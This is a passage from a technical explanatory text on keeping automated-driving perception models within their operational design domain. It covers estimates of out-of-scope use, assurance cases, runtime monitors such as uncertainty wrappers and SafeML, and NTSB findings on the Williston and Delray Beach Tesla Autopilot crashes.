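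Estimates from driving data are least certain for rare events. Popov and colleagues estimated how often cars move between eight driving states, which they defined by speed, braking and whether the car is at an intersection. In their recordings, cars travelling fast between intersections began to brake 2,870 times without first leaving that speed range. The corresponding change at an intersection occurred twice. For a count of two, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about 0.2 to 7, a thirtyfold range. Leaving the scope should also be rare, so an estimate of p_out may be based on similarly small counts.

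The target applies to images of stop signs, so p_out has to be the share of stop sign images that the car takes outside the scope. A manufacturer is more likely to have data on kilometres or hours driven. If a car drives 0.05% of its kilometres in a country outside the scope, and that country has three times as many stop signs per kilometre, p_out is about 0.0015 instead of 0.0005, and the limit falls from 0.0015 to 0.0005.

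Measurements of real use suggest caution about very small estimates of the chance of leaving the scope. In IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* (2019), volunteers drove for four weeks in cars with driver assistance meant for freeways, including a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. After a software update, drivers used Pilot Assist for 20% of their freeway miles and 11% of their miles on other main roads. At these rates, if a driver covers equal distances on both kinds of road, about 35% of the system's use is outside freeways. One driver used it for 30% of the miles on other main roads.

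Some of these drivers may have thought they were following the manual. IIHS points out that manuals often recommend such systems for "highway use" without saying whether a main road with junctions counts. The stop sign detector has a much wider scope, and drivers don't choose when to switch it on, so its p_out should be far lower. But the Volvo figures show that a manufacturer could be badly wrong to assume that people use a system only where it is meant to be used.

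p_out also grows with time, because signs, buildings and vehicles change while the test images stay the same. Kläs and colleagues treat it as a function of time that never decreases, and their 0.0005 is its value at one particular date. Suppose it starts at 0.0005 and rises by 0.0005 a year. After two years it is 0.0015 and the limit without warnings has fallen to 0.0005. After three years no test result is good enough. A manufacturer who wants the approval to last two years would therefore have to meet the stricter limit from the start, with fewer than about 25 misses instead of 106, or plan to retest the model on new images.

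According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), nobody can fully characterise how often each input occurs in a task as complex as automated driving, so any failure rate is an approximation. This affects both e_in and p_out, but e_in is an average over many images, so a moderate error in their frequencies often changes it only moderately. An error in p_out directly changes the total, because every use outside the scope counts as a failure.

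An average p_out also hides large differences between trips. A car in Munich is almost certainly in Germany, while a car on a bridge over the Rhine may not be. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* describes a component that estimates, for the current image, the probability of being out of scope and adds it to the other uncertainty. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes forecasting the probability that the vehicle will exceed its ODD limits and warning the driver at two thresholds. Such estimates can be used during a trip to identify unreliable readings, but a manufacturer still needs an average over all trips to show before release that the component meets its target.

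### Whether to assume failure outside the scope

Counting every stop sign outside the scope as missed is harsh. French and German stop signs look much alike, and a model trained on one would probably recognise most of the other. If the model misses only 20% of the signs outside its scope, the limit without warnings is

(0.002 − 0.20 × 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0019

With a p_out of 0.0005, choosing 100% instead of 20% lowers the limit only moderately, from 0.0019 to 0.0015. With a p_out of 0.005, the limit at 20% is about 0.001, which a good model might achieve, but at 100% no model can meet the target.

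Kläs and colleagues keep the worst case because infinitely many inputs lie outside the scope, and nobody can test a representative sample of them. If developers measure the 20% on French images, they have widened the test to France, and p_out covers only what remains untested. A figure based on France is weak evidence about a redesigned German sign, which the model might miss every time.

The worst-case assumption therefore seems right for a claim that has to hold with 99.99% confidence. But it is a poor basis for predicting how many signs a car will miss, so a manufacturer comparing two designs might do better with a realistic guess.

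*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers an intermediate approach for cases where the new conditions are probably no harder than the old. In its example, an automated vehicle has driven safely in a city in winter, and an assessor wants to know how much that record counts as evidence of safety in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Before any testing, the assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most one situation in 10,000.

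The method searches through the many sets of prior beliefs that fit these few statements and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the confidence that the vehicle fails in at most one summer situation in 1,000 is 84.4%. It rises to 89.9% if the vehicle has also completed 1,000 winter situations without a failure. In effect, the 1,000 winter situations replace about 120 summer ones.

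This would help with the stop sign detector in only a few cases. The confidence is far below 99.99%, and it depends on the belief that the new conditions are no harder. Someone who tested the detector in summer and wants to make a claim about winter has no reason to believe that.

### The calculation as part of an assurance case

A number such as 0.0015 is only as reliable as the reasons for the figures used to calculate it. Engineers give these reasons in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system meets a stated claim, with its supporting evidence and assumptions. When the claim is about safety, they often call it a safety case. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues note in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) that automated vehicles need a safety argument to obtain type approval under EU rules.

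Kläs and colleagues divide the argument for a machine-learning component into two branches. The first is that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the second is that the component meets its numerical target. The second branch needs a separate claim for each figure in the formula: the miss rate in the test, p_out, the two detection rates and the quality of the test data. The first branch matters when a target is easy to meet, because developers could otherwise stop once they met it and leave faults that they could remove with little effort.

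According to Kläs and colleagues, earlier assurance cases for machine learning quantified only the test results and discussed scope and warnings in words, if at all. This can make a system look safer than it is, because the risk of leaving the scope isn't counted toward the permitted risk. It can also block a system that is safe enough. In the example, a system with a measured upper limit of 0.0023 misses the target of 0.002 on the test alone, but meets it once the calculation includes p_out and both kinds of warning, provided the labels are correct.

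An argument about scope also has to remain true after release. Loba and colleagues consider it inevitable that vehicles in open traffic will sometimes leave their ODD. Their example is automated motorway trucks whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The argument needs evidence that a truck recognises heavy snow, then classifies itself as outside its ODD and stops safely. After release, the manufacturer tracks how often trucks fail to detect snow. If this happens more often than assumed, the manufacturer may have to revise the assumption, improve the sensors or narrow the ODD.

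p_out could be tracked in the same way, at least in part. Position records would show how often the cars leave Germany. They wouldn't show how often a car meets a new kind of sign, and a model that misses the sign leaves no record of it, so someone has to check a sample of the images.

### Combining many conditions in a Bayesian network

The formula reduces everything outside the scope to a single number. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) instead connects individual conditions in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. When the car observes some variables, the network updates the probabilities of the others.

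Their example is the object detector of a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and trace the events that could cause it back to conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. The resulting fault tree becomes part of the network. Other variables describe how completely the training data cover the relevant situations, how well the developers have tested the model, and how uncertain the model is. They measure this uncertainty by running the neural network several times with random parts switched off and seeing how much its outputs vary.

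A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the car's sensors indicate a 90% chance of light fog and a 10% chance of dense fog, and the table gives the detector a 99% chance of working correctly in light fog and 70% in dense fog. The network's estimate is

(0.90 × 99%) + (0.10 × 70%) = 96.1%

This formula uses the same weighting as the one for the stop sign detector, but replaces the assumed 100% failure rate with a separate figure for dense fog. That is an improvement if the 70% comes from tests in dense fog. If the 70% is a guess, the 96.1% is partly a guess too, and the decimal place overstates its precision.

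Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance have experts fill in many of the tables at first and refine them later with data from operation or simulation. The tables can grow quickly. Their ODD has three levels of rain, five of fog, three of snow, five of outside light and three of speed, so a variable that depended directly on all five conditions would need a table with 675 rows. Intermediate variables reduce this number, but only by assuming that some conditions affect the detector separately. That assumption can fail, because fog at night may be worse than the separate effects of fog and darkness would suggest.

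They demonstrated the network in a driving simulator, where it calculated a confidence value as the weather changed. They don't report comparing these values with how often the detector was right, so we don't know whether a confidence of 90% means that the detector is right nine times in ten. The network can help a car react to its surroundings, but it doesn't yet support a claim such as "at most 0.002 with 99.99% confidence". The simpler formula is more convincing support for such a claim because its one doubtful number is stated explicitly and it assumes the worst about everything the developers have not tested.

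Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, also want an estimate for each condition, but they consider a Bayesian network of a whole system too difficult to build and maintain. Instead, they divide the ODD of a single component into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and count successes and failures in each. They tested this on a detector that found 65% of the people in a set of driving images (16,101 of 24,650). It also found 65% in clear daylight, but 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

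To avoid reading too much into small samples, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation. The estimated success rate for fog at dawn or dusk is then 6/24, or 25%, with a high stated uncertainty. The detector missed the only truck in fog at night, so the estimate there is 1/3 instead of 0. For a situation without any data, the same rule gives 1/2, which implies a failure rate of 50%, where Kläs and colleagues would assume 100%. The high uncertainty should warn engineers not to rely on that 50%, but anyone who copies only the estimate into a safety calculation loses the warning.

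Herd and colleagues then combine the situations into an overall figure, weighting each by how often it occurs. They acknowledge that this figure leaves out conditions nobody has met or thought of. Dividing the scope more finely improves the estimate of e_in and shows where the detector is weak, but a p_out is still needed for the unforeseen conditions.

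## Detecting during use that a model has left its scope

A manufacturer can use an estimate of p_out to predict how often its cars will leave a model's scope, but not to detect whether a particular car is outside it now. That requires a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks during use whether the car can rely on the model's output. Some monitors check the car's situation against written limits, some compare a batch of recent inputs with the training data, and some check each input by itself.

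### Checking written limits

For the simplest monitor, engineers choose *scope factors*, measurable quantities that bound the scope, and give each a permitted range. For the German sign reader, they might require a position inside Germany, a date before the next planned change to road signs, and a speed no higher than in the tests. If the test images contain no snow, they might also require a temperature above freezing. The monitor reads these values as the car drives and raises an alarm when one leaves its range, which requires no machine learning.

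A full operational design domain (ODD) can contain many interdependent conditions, and hand-written rules for them may conflict. *VeriODD* (2025) presents a tool that translates an ODD from a readable text file into logical formulas. The tool passes these to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. The solver determines whether the ODD is consistent and whether the current conditions satisfy it. If one rule required at least 60 km/h and another allowed at most 50 km/h, the solver would report that no situation satisfies both. The evaluation used 145 unit tests and ODD examples from a vehicle manufacturer. It covers the translation and the logic, but the result in a real car also depends on what the sensors can measure.

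A car can't easily measure whether snow covers the next sign, so its developers set a limit on a substitute quantity, temperature. The monitor then raises a needless alarm on every dry, frosty day and misses old snow still stuck to a sign at 4 °C. A higher limit would catch more of the snow but cause more needless alarms.

Dario and colleagues tested a monitor that uses the aircraft's position and orientation to detect when their runway model is outside its operational design domain (ODD). It rejected 20.5% of 2,212 ordinary test images, although the model was right on more than three quarters of those it rejected. They count these rejections as a drawback because the aircraft loses usable answers. But the rejected images were outside the ODD, so the monitor worked as designed. The rejections of correct answers are false alarms only if the monitor is meant to detect errors rather than use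 outside the model's scope.

Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify rules like these and authorities can certify them. But somebody has to think of each limit beforehand.

### The uncertainty wrapper

Software that has to decide whether to brake can make better use of a probability than of the yes or no that a limit gives. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced a wrapper that surrounds an existing model and estimates the probability that its current output is wrong, without access to the model's internal workings. One part of the wrapper deals with input quality and another with scope.

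For input quality, developers choose factors such as rain, darkness, motion blur or dirt on the lens, which the car measures with sensors or other models. An algorithm then builds a *decision tree*, a series of questions about these factors. The first question might be whether it is dark, the second how hard it is raining, and the third how far away the object is. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, a group of situations in which the model's error rate is similar. Engineers can read the tree and judge whether its questions make sense.

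Next, the developers sort fresh images that represent the scope into the leaves and count the model's errors in each. They set each leaf's uncertainty to an upper limit on its error rate instead of the measured rate. At 99.9% confidence, a leaf with no errors in 200 images has an uncertainty of 3.4%.

The scope part collects factors such as the GPS position and turns them into a value of p_out for the current situation. It can use fixed limits or measure how similar the current data are to the data from development. Let u_in be the uncertainty from the leaf. If every output outside the scope counts as wrong, the worst case that Kläs and colleagues assume, the two parts combine as

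u = u_in × (1 − p_out) + p_out

This is the formula for the failure probability before release, applied to one image. If u_in is 0.7% and p_out is 0.1%, the uncertainty is 0.8%. On a bridge over the Rhine, p_out might be 30%, and the same u_in would then give an uncertainty of 30.5%, even for a clear image.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, evaluated a wrapper that also uses the repeated images a car takes of the same sign. They took 1,307 image series from the German benchmark and added artificial rain, haze, darkness, backlight, dirt and other faults, in combinations drawn from German weather records and street locations. The model misread 7.89% of the individual images. Taking a majority vote over the model's readings of a sign so far reduced the average error rate to 5.57%,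 and the rate at the tenth image was 3.69%.

The wrapper could guarantee an uncertainty of 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence, in 65.9% of cases. It gave its lowest uncertainty in almost twice as many cases as a wrapper that processed each image separately, and that uncertainty was less than half as high. Groß and colleagues also compared the estimates using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). A lower score is better, and it fell from 0.0661 to 0.0356.

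Multiplying the uncertainties of successive images produced estimates that were much too confident. If two images each have a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives 1%, which is correct only if the errors are independent. But the rain or dirt that spoils one image usually spoils the next.

The real confidence is probably lower than 99.9% because of the same dependence. The images used to set the limits came from only 392 series, each repeated 28 times with different artificial weather.

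Another drawback of decision trees is that their uncertainty estimates can change abruptly. A pedestrian 14.9 metres away can get a very different estimate from one 15.1 metres away because the two fall in different leaves. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* tested five smoother alternatives on pedestrian detection in a driving simulator. The best, which averages many trees, improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.122 to 0.119, but it often underestimated the error rate, which the single tree rarely did. The single tree therefore seems the better choice for a safety function, despite its abrupt steps.

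None of these results tests the scope compliance model. Groß and colleagues left it out and used only images from inside the scope, and the pedestrian study evaluated only the estimates for input quality. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the wrapper to models that identify types of blood cell, and also omitted the scope model because all the samples were in scope. It suggests that a patient's age or the usual range of the measurements could serve as scope factors. According to Fraunhofer IESE, the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements. The published figures support using wrappers to estimate the effect of poor images, but provide little evidence of how well a wrapper estimates p_out.

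### Comparing a batch of inputs with the training data

Written limits miss any change that nobody thought to list. In 2020, researchers from Fraunhofer IESE and elsewhere proposed *SafeML*, a method that looks for such changes in the data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* describes its two phases. During design, developers record the statistical distribution of the training data. During use, the system collects a batch of inputs, measures how far their distribution is from the recorded one, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

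Suppose the developers measure each image's brightness on a scale from 0 to 100. For any level, they can compare the share of training images that are darker with the share of live images that are darker. If 10% of the training images are darker than 30 but 60% of the live batch are, the gap at that level is 0.5. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance* is the largest gap at any level, and the *Wasserstein distance* adds up the gaps over the whole scale. If every live image is darker than every training image, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 1 no matter how much darker they are, while the Wasserstein distance grows as the live images get darker.

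A threshold on distance doesn't say how likely the model is to be wrong. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, therefore replaced it with a curve that converts distance into an expected error rate. They built the curve for a network that reads German traffic signs:

1. They described each image by the output of the network's last layer, which they condensed from 100 numbers to 11.
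2. They made out-of-scope images by adding artificial fog and frost to ordinary ones.
3. They put together batches of 50 images, ranging from batches the network read entirely correctly to batches it misread entirely.
4. They measured each batch's distance from the training data, averaged over the 11 numbers.
5. They fitted a curve to the results, with distance as the input and the share of misread images as the output.

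In use, the system measures the distance for its latest 50 images and reads the estimated error rate off the curve. The estimate is 0 if the distance is below all those in the calibration, and 1 if it is above all of them.

The network was 99.6% accurate on ordinary images and about 64% accurate on the test set with fog and frost. Farhad and colleagues tested the estimate on new images with fog and frost, then frost and snow, and then two kinds of blur. They rejected a batch when the estimate exceeded 50% and counted a batch as bad when the network misclassified more than half of its images.

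| Corruption in the test | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost | 11 rejected, 0 of them needlessly, 1 bad batch missed | 14 rejected, 7 needlessly, 2 missed |
| Frost and snow | 14 rejected, 7 needlessly, 3 missed | 20 rejected, 13 needlessly, 1 missed |
| Motion blur and defocus | 13 rejected, 5 needlessly, 0 missed | 16 rejected, 8 needlessly, 0 missed |

Encouragingly, the estimate worked on blur even though the calibration contained none. But each test had only about eight bad batches. The counts for fog and frost are also slightly inconsistent, implying 12 bad batches under one distance and 9 under the other for the same images.

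A limit of 50% is also very lenient. The stop sign detector discussed earlier is allowed to miss at most one sign in 500 without a warning, and a monitor that reacts only when half the signs are wrong would let it far exceed that rate. Lowering the limit to 40% made many more batches count as bad. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov version then rejected 139 batches, 16 of them needlessly, and missed 15 bad ones.

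SafeML's older fixed thresholds did much worse on the same images. With the Wasserstein distance, the published threshold caught every bad batch but also rejected 353 good ones. After Farhad and colleagues retuned it, the threshold missed 100 bad batches.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* gives another demonstration, using a different network. The estimated error rate ranged from 0 to 0.11 for ten batches of traffic signs and from 0.88 to 1.00 for ten batches of house numbers. House numbers are an easy case because they look quite unlike traffic signs and no answer from a traffic-sign classifier can be correct for them.

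The article's other example, a person detector trained on everyday photographs, is closer to what happens on the road. The estimate was 0.01 to 0.15 on similar photographs and 0.43 to 0.47 on street scenes from Cityscapes. But the article doesn't compare these values with the detector's actual error rate on Cityscapes, so the higher values may reflect different scenery and a different camera more than missed people.

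### The delay of waiting for a batch

Farhad and colleagues chose 50 images because, with fewer, the distances didn't reliably separate images the network classified correctly from those it misclassified. The number depends on the data, and in a simulated set of driving records their method gave 140.

The time needed to collect a batch depends on how varied its images must be. A camera that takes 30 images a second fills a batch of 50 in under two seconds, but those images all show nearly the same scene. To represent the general conditions, a batch needs images of different signs. If a car passes one sign every 500 metres, photographing 50 signs takes 25 kilometres, or 15 minutes at 100 km/h.

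A sliding window, which drops the oldest image whenever a new one arrives, gives a new estimate at every sign but doesn't remove the delay. Ten signs after the car crosses a border, 40 of the 50 images in the window are still from the previous country.

Testing in batches also tends to miss single odd inputs. Replacing one image out of 50 changes the share of images below any brightness level by at most 1/50, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can change by at most 0.02. One snow-covered stop sign on an otherwise clear road will therefore hardly ever trigger an alarm, even though an error on that image may matter most.

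This makes batch comparison better suited to slow changes than to emergencies. It could reveal that a lens is clouding over, or that after a few years a fleet's images no longer resemble the training data. Developers could then retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, two of the responses Fraunhofer IESE suggests.

### Scoring single images

An *out-of-distribution detector* can work from a single image, scoring how unusual it is and raising an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Dario and colleagues tested two simple monitors of this kind, alongside their check of the aircraft's position.

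One monitor uses only the image. It measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejects the image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all of the training images. The other monitor checks the numbers in the model's last layer. During training, it records the ranges of these numbers when the model is right, and in use it rejects any image whose numbers fall outside those ranges. Dario and colleagues don't class this second monitor as an out-of-distribution detector, because an odd result may come from the model rather than the image.

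From the published results on the ordinary test images, one can work out how well each monitor separated good answers from bad ones.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of rejected images that were errors | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Position and orientation | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model's last layer | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
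| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only the monitor on the last layer did much better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors still reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

The check of image properties did far better on images that Dario and colleagues had degraded with software. It rejected every image with heavy random noise. It also rejected 95% of the images in the heaviest fog, although the model was right on most of them.

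Its success also depended heavily on the kind of image damage. When the damage was of medium strength, it caught all the errors caused by defocus but only 16% of those caused by a blur like frosted glass. Both make an image less sharp, and a developer who had tested only defocus would have had no reason to expect the difference.

### Asking a vision-language model to name the conditions

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can name what an image shows, such as heavy rain, a missing lane marking or a damaged sign, instead of calculating how unusual the image is. The car's software can then compare the answer with the operational design domain (ODD). Developers can add a new condition by describing it in words, without retraining the model.

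*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), a study from Volkswagen and several research partners, tested how well GPT-4o could identify 232 kinds of road marking, sign, scenery, weather and other condition, using ten images of each. Given a plain list of all 232, the model named the right one for 40% of the images. Splitting the task among five prompts, each addressing the model as an expert in one category, raised the figure to 59%. Adding detailed instructions for reasoning step by step raised it to 73%.

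With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%, Llama 4 Maverick 67% and the smaller Molmo 45%. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for a system to rely on the model alone for monitoring its ODD on board. They consider it more useful for checking routes in advance, when people can correct the mistakes. The best method also needed five requests and about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions per image, which is a lot for a moving car.

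The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so 73% is probably well below what is possible now. But the images were mostly taken by day and chosen to show each condition clearly, and images from a camera on a wet night will be less clear.

Each image had only one label, so the researchers couldn't tell whether other conditions the model reported were present. They measured false reports on a second dataset, which had fewer and more common kinds of object. On that dataset, Gemini found 98% of the objects, but 29% of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 18% of its reports were wrong.

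### Why the detection rate can't be measured

A monitor for scope compliance has a false alarm rate, the share of uses inside the scope that it flags, and a detection rate, the share of uses outside the scope that it flags. Developers can measure the false alarm rate with a representative sample from inside the scope, which they need anyway to test the model. To measure the detection rate, they would need a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

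Nobody has a sample that covers everything outside a model's scope. For a model that reads German signs, out-of-scope inputs include French signs, signs Germany has yet to design, stickers, film sets, images from broken cameras and countless things nobody has thought of. Kläs and colleagues describe detecting such inputs as *one-class classification*, which means learning to tell one class from everything else with examples of only that class.

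Developers can still collect some out-of-scope images and count how many the detector flags. Suppose it flags 95% of French signs and 10% of redesigned German ones. If French signs make up nine tenths of the out-of-scope uses, the overall detection rate is 86.5%, and if they make up one tenth, it is 18.5%. The overall rate therefore depends on how often each kind occurs, and it leaves out any kind missing from the collection. The two blurs in the runway experiment show that detection rates can differ this much even between similar conditions.

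Kläs and colleagues conclude that developers should use advanced detectors, but that relying on them in a quantitative safety argument is questionable. They see the detectors as a last line of defence that will catch at least some of what the developers overlooked. Tests on shared datasets can show which of two detectors is better on those data, but they don't give an absolute detection rate. By contrast, the GPS check looks for one specific event, the car leaving Germany, so engineers can estimate how often the check would miss it.

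Farhad and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using stand-ins for the missing sample. Besides corrupting images, they suggest leaving one class of sign out of the training data and treating it as unknown. The good results on blur suggest that a curve calibrated on one kind of damage can work for another. But SafeML's older thresholds came from left-out classes, and most of them failed on fog and frost. Retuning them didn't help, so using fixed thresholds may have caused the failures as much as the stand-ins did. Farhad and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other data.

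Dario and colleagues come closest to a reply when they note that an evaluation depends on how well the data represent the threats a monitor targets. This suggests making narrower claims. Developers can't show that a detector flags 90% of everything outside the scope, but with enough images of fog they can show that it flags 90% of images taken in fog with less than 50 metres of visibility. They could use that claim in a safety argument, as with the GPS check. Vision-language models suit this approach because their developers test them on a list of named conditions. Kläs and colleagues' objection still applies to conditions that are not on any list, which are the main reason for having a general detector.

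Developers should measure false alarms on fresh data from real use, not on the data that set the thresholds. The check of image properties rejects only values more extreme than nearly all of those in the training images, yet it rejected 19% of the ordinary test images. The test images showed different runways from the training data, and some were outside the ODD.

### Which monitor would catch the British speed limit sign

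The British "50" sign looks almost exactly like a German one, but its limit is in miles per hour. The table shows how each kind of monitor would probably respond to this sign and three others if the model was trained on German signs in summer.

| Sign | Written limits | Batch comparison | Single-image detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| British "50" | Alarm, from the position | Late, if at all | No alarm |
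| American "speed limit 50" | Alarm, from the position | Alarm after many signs | Probably an alarm |
| German stop sign half covered by snow | Only if a temperature limit applies | Only if many signs have snow | Possibly an alarm |
| Newly introduced German sign | Only if the developers knew the date | Unlikely while the sign is rare | Possibly an alarm |

Only the position check is dependable for the British sign. A detector that compares the image with the training data finds hundreds of close matches, all German "50" signs, and the numbers in the model's last layer look normal too. A better detector wouldn't help, because nothing about the image is unusual.

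Hodge and colleagues mention a fault that seems similar, in which one piece of software calculates a temperature in Celsius but the rest of the system is designed for Fahrenheit. In that case, however, the numbers would be unusual, so comparing them with earlier data could reveal the mistake.

A batch of British signs might eventually look different from the training data, because other signs in it have different lettering or designs. By then, the car could have driven many kilometres with the wrong limit. A vision-language model given the whole scene might infer the country from place names or from traffic driving on the left, but GPS provides the same information more reliably and with less computation.

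The position check needs a map of borders and a rule for each country's units. A GPS error of a few metres makes no difference at a Channel port, but it could matter on a road between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, where speed limits change from miles to kilometres per hour at the border.

### What a system can do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car has a suitable response, and some responses do more harm than others when the alarm is false. Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before release what the system will do immediately, how engineers will assess the alarm afterwards and how they will fix the cause. Ünal and colleagues note that some responses are possible before the drive starts: a system can refuse to switch on outside its ODD, and an operator can keep its vehicles off roads that exceed their abilities.

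During a drive, the mildest response is to ignore the doubtful output. The car can instead use the speed limit stored in its map, or switch to a simpler algorithm that performs worse but that engineers have shown to be safe.

Slowing down gives the car more time and more images. The extra images help when the problem is poor image quality. In Groß and colleagues' experiment, the error rate fell with each further image of the same sign. They help much less when the model is out of scope, because ten clear images of a British "50" all give the same wrong speed. Slowing down still makes a crash less severe and gives a driver longer to react.

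Handing over to the driver works if the driver is ready. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the alarm has to come well before the system fails. This is one reason the timing of Tesla's monitor for poor camera visibility matters. A GPS check can warn the driver well before the border, because the route is known in advance. A detector that responds to the image of a stop sign may give only a few seconds' warning.

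If nobody takes over, the car can perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, usually by stopping in the safest place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder. This is the most drastic response, and Ünal and colleagues warn that an unnecessary one is itself a hazard in dense traffic. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of signs and a car passes 100 signs an hour, it raises about one false alarm an hour. That is tolerable if the car only ignores a reading or slows a little, but not if it stops on a motorway each time. So it makes sense to let a weak detector trigger only mild responses, and to stop only when a dependable check raises an alarm or several warnings occur at once. With the uncertainty estimates from Farhad and colleagues' method, the same car could also respond at a lower uncertainty near a school than on an empty road.

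## Who must keep a driver-assistance system within its conditions

A car may be able to detect that it has left the conditions its partial automation (Level 2) system was built for. Since 2017, American safety agencies and Tesla have disagreed about whether such a system should refuse to work outside those conditions or leave the choice to the driver.

The dispute grew out of two fatal crashes in Florida, in which Teslas using Autopilot drove into the sides of trucks. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes. The board determines causes and makes recommendations, but it can't order anyone to follow them.

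### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling along US Highway 27A near Williston at 74 mph, 9 mph above the speed limit. An oncoming truck turned left across its path, and neither the Tesla nor its driver braked. The car struck the trailer and passed underneath it, killing its driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

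US-27A has two lanes in each direction and an earth median, but side roads join it directly. In the owner's manual, Tesla said Autosteer was intended only for "highways and limited-access roads" with a fully attentive driver. Vehicles can enter and leave a limited-access road only by ramps. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, called the warning ambiguous because US-27A is arguably a highway. He also doubted that many owners read the manual. Another passage referred more clearly to freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps.

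The car had the information to apply this limit. Its software classified roads using GPS, commercial map data and speed signs read by the camera, but Tesla used the classification to cap the car's speed, not to decide whether Autopilot could be switched on. Earlier in the trip, on a two-lane road without a median, Autopilot allowed up to 5 mph above the speed limit. On US-27A, which the software classed as a "preferred" road, it would have allowed up to 90 mph.

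The recorded data show no sign that the car's sensors identified the truck. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were on but did not activate. Tesla had designed them for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and none of the manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in their cars up to the 2016 model year. The system therefore missed the truck without malfunctioning. Trucks rarely cross roads that vehicles enter and leave only by ramps, so this limitation matters much less there.

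Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. It checked the driver's attention by measuring the turning force of hands on the steering wheel, and it detected hands for a total of 25 seconds. The longest stretch without them was nearly six minutes. The car displayed seven messages telling the driver to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime, but the second, louder chime never sounded. The driver held the wheel about as much as the car required, but far less than the manual required.

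The NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

### Delray Beach, 2019

Nearly three years later, shortly before sunrise on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling at 69 mph on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, where the limit is 55 mph. A truck leaving a farm rolled past a stop sign and across the highway, and the car went under its trailer. The car's driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists 34 side roads and private driveways along the surrounding five miles.

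By then the conditions in Tesla's manual were more specific. Autopilot was for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic, not for city streets, winding roads with sharp curves, or bad weather with poor visibility. But drivers could still switch it on wherever the lane markings were adequate.

Tesla told the NTSB that the camera system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck as an object or threat. The emergency braking required the camera and radar to agree, but their detections never matched. As in the Williston crash, Tesla had not designed the braking for crossing traffic.

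This driver behaved quite differently from the one in the first crash. He switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before it. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at that speed it would have given its first warning only after about 25 seconds, when it had travelled another 2,500 feet. A somewhat faster warning would have made no difference. If the car had prevented him from switching on Autosteer, he would have had to steer, which would have given him a reason to watch the road. We can't know whether he would then have seen the truck in time.

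The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. This time it also listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing cause, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

### The recommendation and the replies

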